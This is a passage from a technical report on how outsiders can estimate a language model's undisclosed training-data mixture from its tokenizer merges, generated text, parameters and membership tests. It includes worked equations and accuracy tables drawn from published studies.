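The objection applies less to answering owners' requests, because the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. Developers already search whole corpora for matching passages when they remove duplicates. Deciding what counts as a match is harder, since a corpus may contain a quotation from the work, a translation of it or a copy taken from someone else's site.

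The European Commission recommends a simpler, voluntary version, in which providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and trained on content from a domain that is not in the published list. Any developer that kept the address of each page could answer easily, but the answers could mislead. Other sites often republish articles, as Fan and colleagues found with the *New York Times*, so a truthful "no" about a newspaper's domain would not show that the model had never trained on its articles.

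## Estimating an undisclosed mixture from the released model

When a developer does not publish its mixture, outsiders can estimate the shares of broad data categories from a released tokenizer, the model's generated text or its parameters, because all three depend on the training data. No published method recovers a full table of sources and sampling weights.

| Evidence | Shares of the mixture | Sources | Single works |
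|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Languages and code, in the data behind the tokenizer | Sometimes whether it included a whole dataset | Nothing |
| Generated text | A few broad categories | Which of several known web corpora a model learned from | Very little |
| Parameters before and after fine-tuning | Categories in a small fine-tuning set | Similar texts, but not the originals | Nothing reliable |
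| Membership tests | Nothing reliable | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, stronger for repeated texts |

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm splits text into single bytes, counts every pair of neighbours and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer lists its merges in order, and many companies publish this list even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs.

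*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate a mixture from the order of a tokenizer's merges. For example, a semicolon followed by a new line is common in code and rare in prose. It was the 25th merge in GPT-3.5's tokenizer and the 52nd in GPT-4o's, which suggests that GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on a smaller share of code.

Suppose a tokenizer's data contains only English text and code. Each unit of English has 20 "th" pairs and no semicolon pairs, while each unit of code has 4 "th" pairs and 12 semicolon pairs. Let $c$ be the share of code. If the semicolon pair merged first, it must have been at least as frequent as "th":

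$$12c \ge 20(1-c) + 4c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c \ge \tfrac{20}{28} \approx 0.71$$

If "th" merged next, ahead of a pair that occurs 9 times per unit of code and never in English, then

$$20(1-c) + 4c \ge 9c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c \le \tfrac{20}{25} = 0.80$$

Two merges therefore place the share of code between 71% and 80%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one beat every other available pair:

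$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \qquad \text{for every other pair } p$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$, $m_t$ is the pair merged at step $t$, and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in category $i$ after the earlier merges. Outsiders must count pairs in their own sample of each category, so the inequalities never all hold. Hayase and colleagues use a linear program to find the shares that violate them least.

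### How accurate the tokenizer method is

They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each kind of mixture. The table shows their results converted to typical errors in percentage points. The simpler methods either measured how compactly a tokenizer encodes each category or sorted its vocabulary into categories.

| Mixture | Random guess | Better of two simpler methods | Merge order |
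|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, code, academic papers) | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Languages are easiest to separate because their common letter pairs differ most. English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary, so they are harder to separate.

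In these tests, the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' data. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to stand in for web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Outsiders who study a commercial tokenizer also have to use substitute text, so 1.7 points is the better guide to the error they can expect.

They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers, estimating each category's share of the training data in bytes. The estimates for GPT-3.5's tokenizer were 62.6% code, 27.3% web text, 6.8% books and 3.2% non-English text. GPT-4o's had an estimated 39.0% non-English text, with 68 languages above 0.1%, and the tokenizer shared by Claude 1 and 2 had an estimated 57.5% code. At LLaMA's rates of 3.3 bytes per token for code and 3.9 for web text, GPT-3.5's 62.6% would be about 66% of the tokens.

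### When the tokenizer learned from different data

The main limit of the method is that it estimates the data behind the tokenizer, which may differ from the data behind the model. LLaMA, whose developers published a table of sources, shows how large the difference can be:

| Source | Published weight in LLaMA's training | Estimate from LLaMA's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82.0% | 11.3% |
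| Books | 4.5% | 23.1% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 8% |

The tokenizer estimates cover English text only, and most of the remainder is code and other European languages. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books, which use a more standard vocabulary than web pages. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. If that were true, the estimate for web pages would be wrong by about 70 points, far more than in any of the controlled tests, so Meta more likely built the tokenizer from separate data.

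Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and Pythia and the first OLMo models both use one built for GPT-NeoX. Models that share a tokenizer can have quite different mixtures, so the estimate that 62.6% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code is not evidence that OpenAI trained the model itself on that much code.

The estimates for books need extra caution. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training data for every tokenizer they studied, including 15.4% for GPT-2's, which was trained on pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI found some books among those pages, but the method may also count carefully written web pages as books.

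A newer method uses the number that a tokenizer gives each token. Tokens created earlier have lower numbers and are usually more common. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, measured this relationship on public corpora and used it to estimate how often each token appears in a hidden one. Adding up these estimates by category gives an estimate of the mixture. They checked the result on SmolLM, a small open model whose tokenizer data is public and consists of 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic textbooks and 1.6% Python code. The method's average relative error was about 6%, against 9.1% for the method of Hayase and colleagues. They could not check it on Qwen or DeepSeek, whose developers have not released the data.

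Developers can make these methods harder to use. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can work without its merge list, so a company could leave the list out. But Hayase and colleagues can rebuild the list if the vocabulary's tokens are still in the order they were created. Keeping the whole tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, is more effective.

### Sampling the model's own text

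A base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, tends to write the kinds of text it learned from. Outsiders can therefore estimate its mixture by generating thousands of samples from an almost empty prompt, sorting them with a classifier and counting each category. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) was an early test of this method on MAP-NEO, an open model with a documented mixture. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Liu, Bertsch and colleagues applied it to a large set of open models and found a correlation of 0.916 between the share of web-like samples and the documented share of web text. A high correlation means the method ranks models well, but its estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

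Classifiers also make mistakes, and *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) corrects for them. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of web pages as code and recognises 95% of real code. If it labels 27% of the samples as code, the true share $c$ satisfies $0.10(1-c) + 0.95c = 0.27$, so $c$ is 20%. With many categories, this becomes a system of equations, $\bar p = C^\top \pi$, where $\bar p$ holds the observed shares, $C$ the classifier's known error rates and $\pi$ the shares to solve for.

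Luo and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the published mixture, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, they scored 95.1% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 94.5% on a small OLMo model. They then fixed all their settings and tried Olmo 3, with an overlap of 86.4%:

| Category | Published share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
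| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| arXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The web estimate is good, but the one for Wikipedia is about 200 times too high. The overlap score barely reflects this error because most of the mixture is web text. Someone who guessed "100% web" for Olmo 3 would score 76.9% without looking at the model. For OLMo 2, the same guess would score 95.5%, better than the 89.2% Luo and colleagues achieved.

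Part of the error may come from counting samples, which probably gives something closer to a share of documents than a share of tokens. This would underestimate sources with long documents, such as scientific papers. The estimates for arXiv were too low for all three generations of OLMo.

Accuracy also falls as the categories get finer. Overlap was 62% to 66% for models trained on the Pile, with 17 categories, and 30% for StarCoder, a code model, with 87 programming languages. Treating C4 and the rest of Common Crawl as separate sources cut LLaMA's score from 95% to 42%, because C4 is filtered Common Crawl text. Accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. Asking for explanatory writing reduced the small OLMo model's score from 94% to 23%.

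Generated text is more useful for identifying which web corpus a model was trained on when an outsider already has that corpus. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier on three filtered web corpora, RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and applied it to text from three models, each trained on one of them. The classifier matched 89% of the generated samples to the right corpus, nearly the same share as for the original pages. The corpora differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject, and the models reproduce these differences. The approach works less well for two datasets that share sources and differ only in proportions.

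All these methods work best on base models. An assistant given an almost empty prompt may just offer to help, and Luo and colleagues warn that later training can shift its output away from the pretraining mixture. Their method also can't find a category that is missing from the list it starts with.

### Working backwards from the parameters

Training on a text moves a model's parameters in a particular direction. If outsiders have the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, they can look for texts that would move them in the same direction. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* to pick 1,000 Wikipedia passages that could replace the hidden training data of a news classifier. A new model trained on these passages classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages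 and 88% for one trained on the original data. The chosen passages did not have to be in the original data, so the method finds useful substitutes but does not identify sources.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate proportions instead. They create a series of models between the base model and the fine-tuned one by averaging their parameters in different ratios. At each point they measure how well a sample text's push lines up with the remaining distance:

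$$m = \frac{\langle -g,\; v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

$v$ is the final parameters minus the current ones, and $-g$ is the direction in which training on the text would move the model. Categories that score highly probably made up a large share of the data.

The best version had an average error of 4.6 percentage points per category with BERT and 10.4 with GPT-2, both small, older models. Guessing equal shares for every category gave an error of 15.4 points, so the gain for GPT-2 was modest. The best version also requires training extra models on known mixtures of similar data.

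Each fine-tuning set had only 5,000 examples, and the categories were groups such as news topics. Pretraining is a much harder case because it starts from random parameters, which developers rarely publish, and uses trillions of tokens that move those parameters in many directions. Neither paper tests its method on pretraining data.

### Testing whether a text was in training

A membership test tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. Models usually predict a text better if they have trained on it, so the simplest tests measure how well the model predicts it. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) uses only the least expected tokens in each text, and evaluates this test on texts from before and after the model's training. Later researchers pointed out that newer texts also differ in subject and vocabulary, so such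 a test may partly detect a text's age.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training more than 4,000 models on random subsets of C4, then comparing how well models trained with and without a given text predicted it. They measured success by the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After one pass through the data, the best result was 0.70, and their largest model, with a billion parameters, reached 0.55. Few outsiders could afford to get even these results, since the test needs many models similar to the target.

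Repetition during training makes texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the score rose from 0.62 with one pass through the data to 0.74 with two passes through half of it. A test should therefore work better on a small source with a high sampling weight than on ordinary web pages.

Several newer tests try to get more evidence from each text about whether a model was trained on it. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares the model's probabilities for difficult tokens with those of a similar reference model, so it needs access to both. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) focuses on how well a model can reconstruct the end of a document from its beginning. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) is designed for models available only through an interface. It notes that detection remains difficult because training sets are enormous and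 the texts in them look much like the texts left out.

A weak membership test is especially unreliable when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates were in the training data, and the test flags 3% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 3 training texts and 9 others, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since the test would miss 97% of the training texts. Replaying a training run, as with OPEN-1B, can confirm a declared corpus, but no membership test can show that a book was absent from an undeclared one.

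Adding up the results of many membership tests does not give an accurate estimate of the mixture. Luo and colleagues tried eleven methods of this kind, and on the models with six categories, none produced an estimate that overlapped the true mixture by more than 49%. The tests detect some kinds of text more easily than others, so the totals partly reflect which texts a model memorizes best.

Whole datasets can leave clearer evidence than single texts, at least in a tokenizer. Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and it occurs 400 times in one dataset and 700 times in the rest of the data. The string becomes a token only if that dataset was included. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, look for many such rare tokens and compare the tokenizer with up to 20 others that they train themselves. They argue that the order of the merges, which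 is used to estimate the mixture's proportions, adds little to this test. A positive result would suggest that the developer used the dataset to build the tokenizer, but it would not show whether, or how often, the model trained on it.
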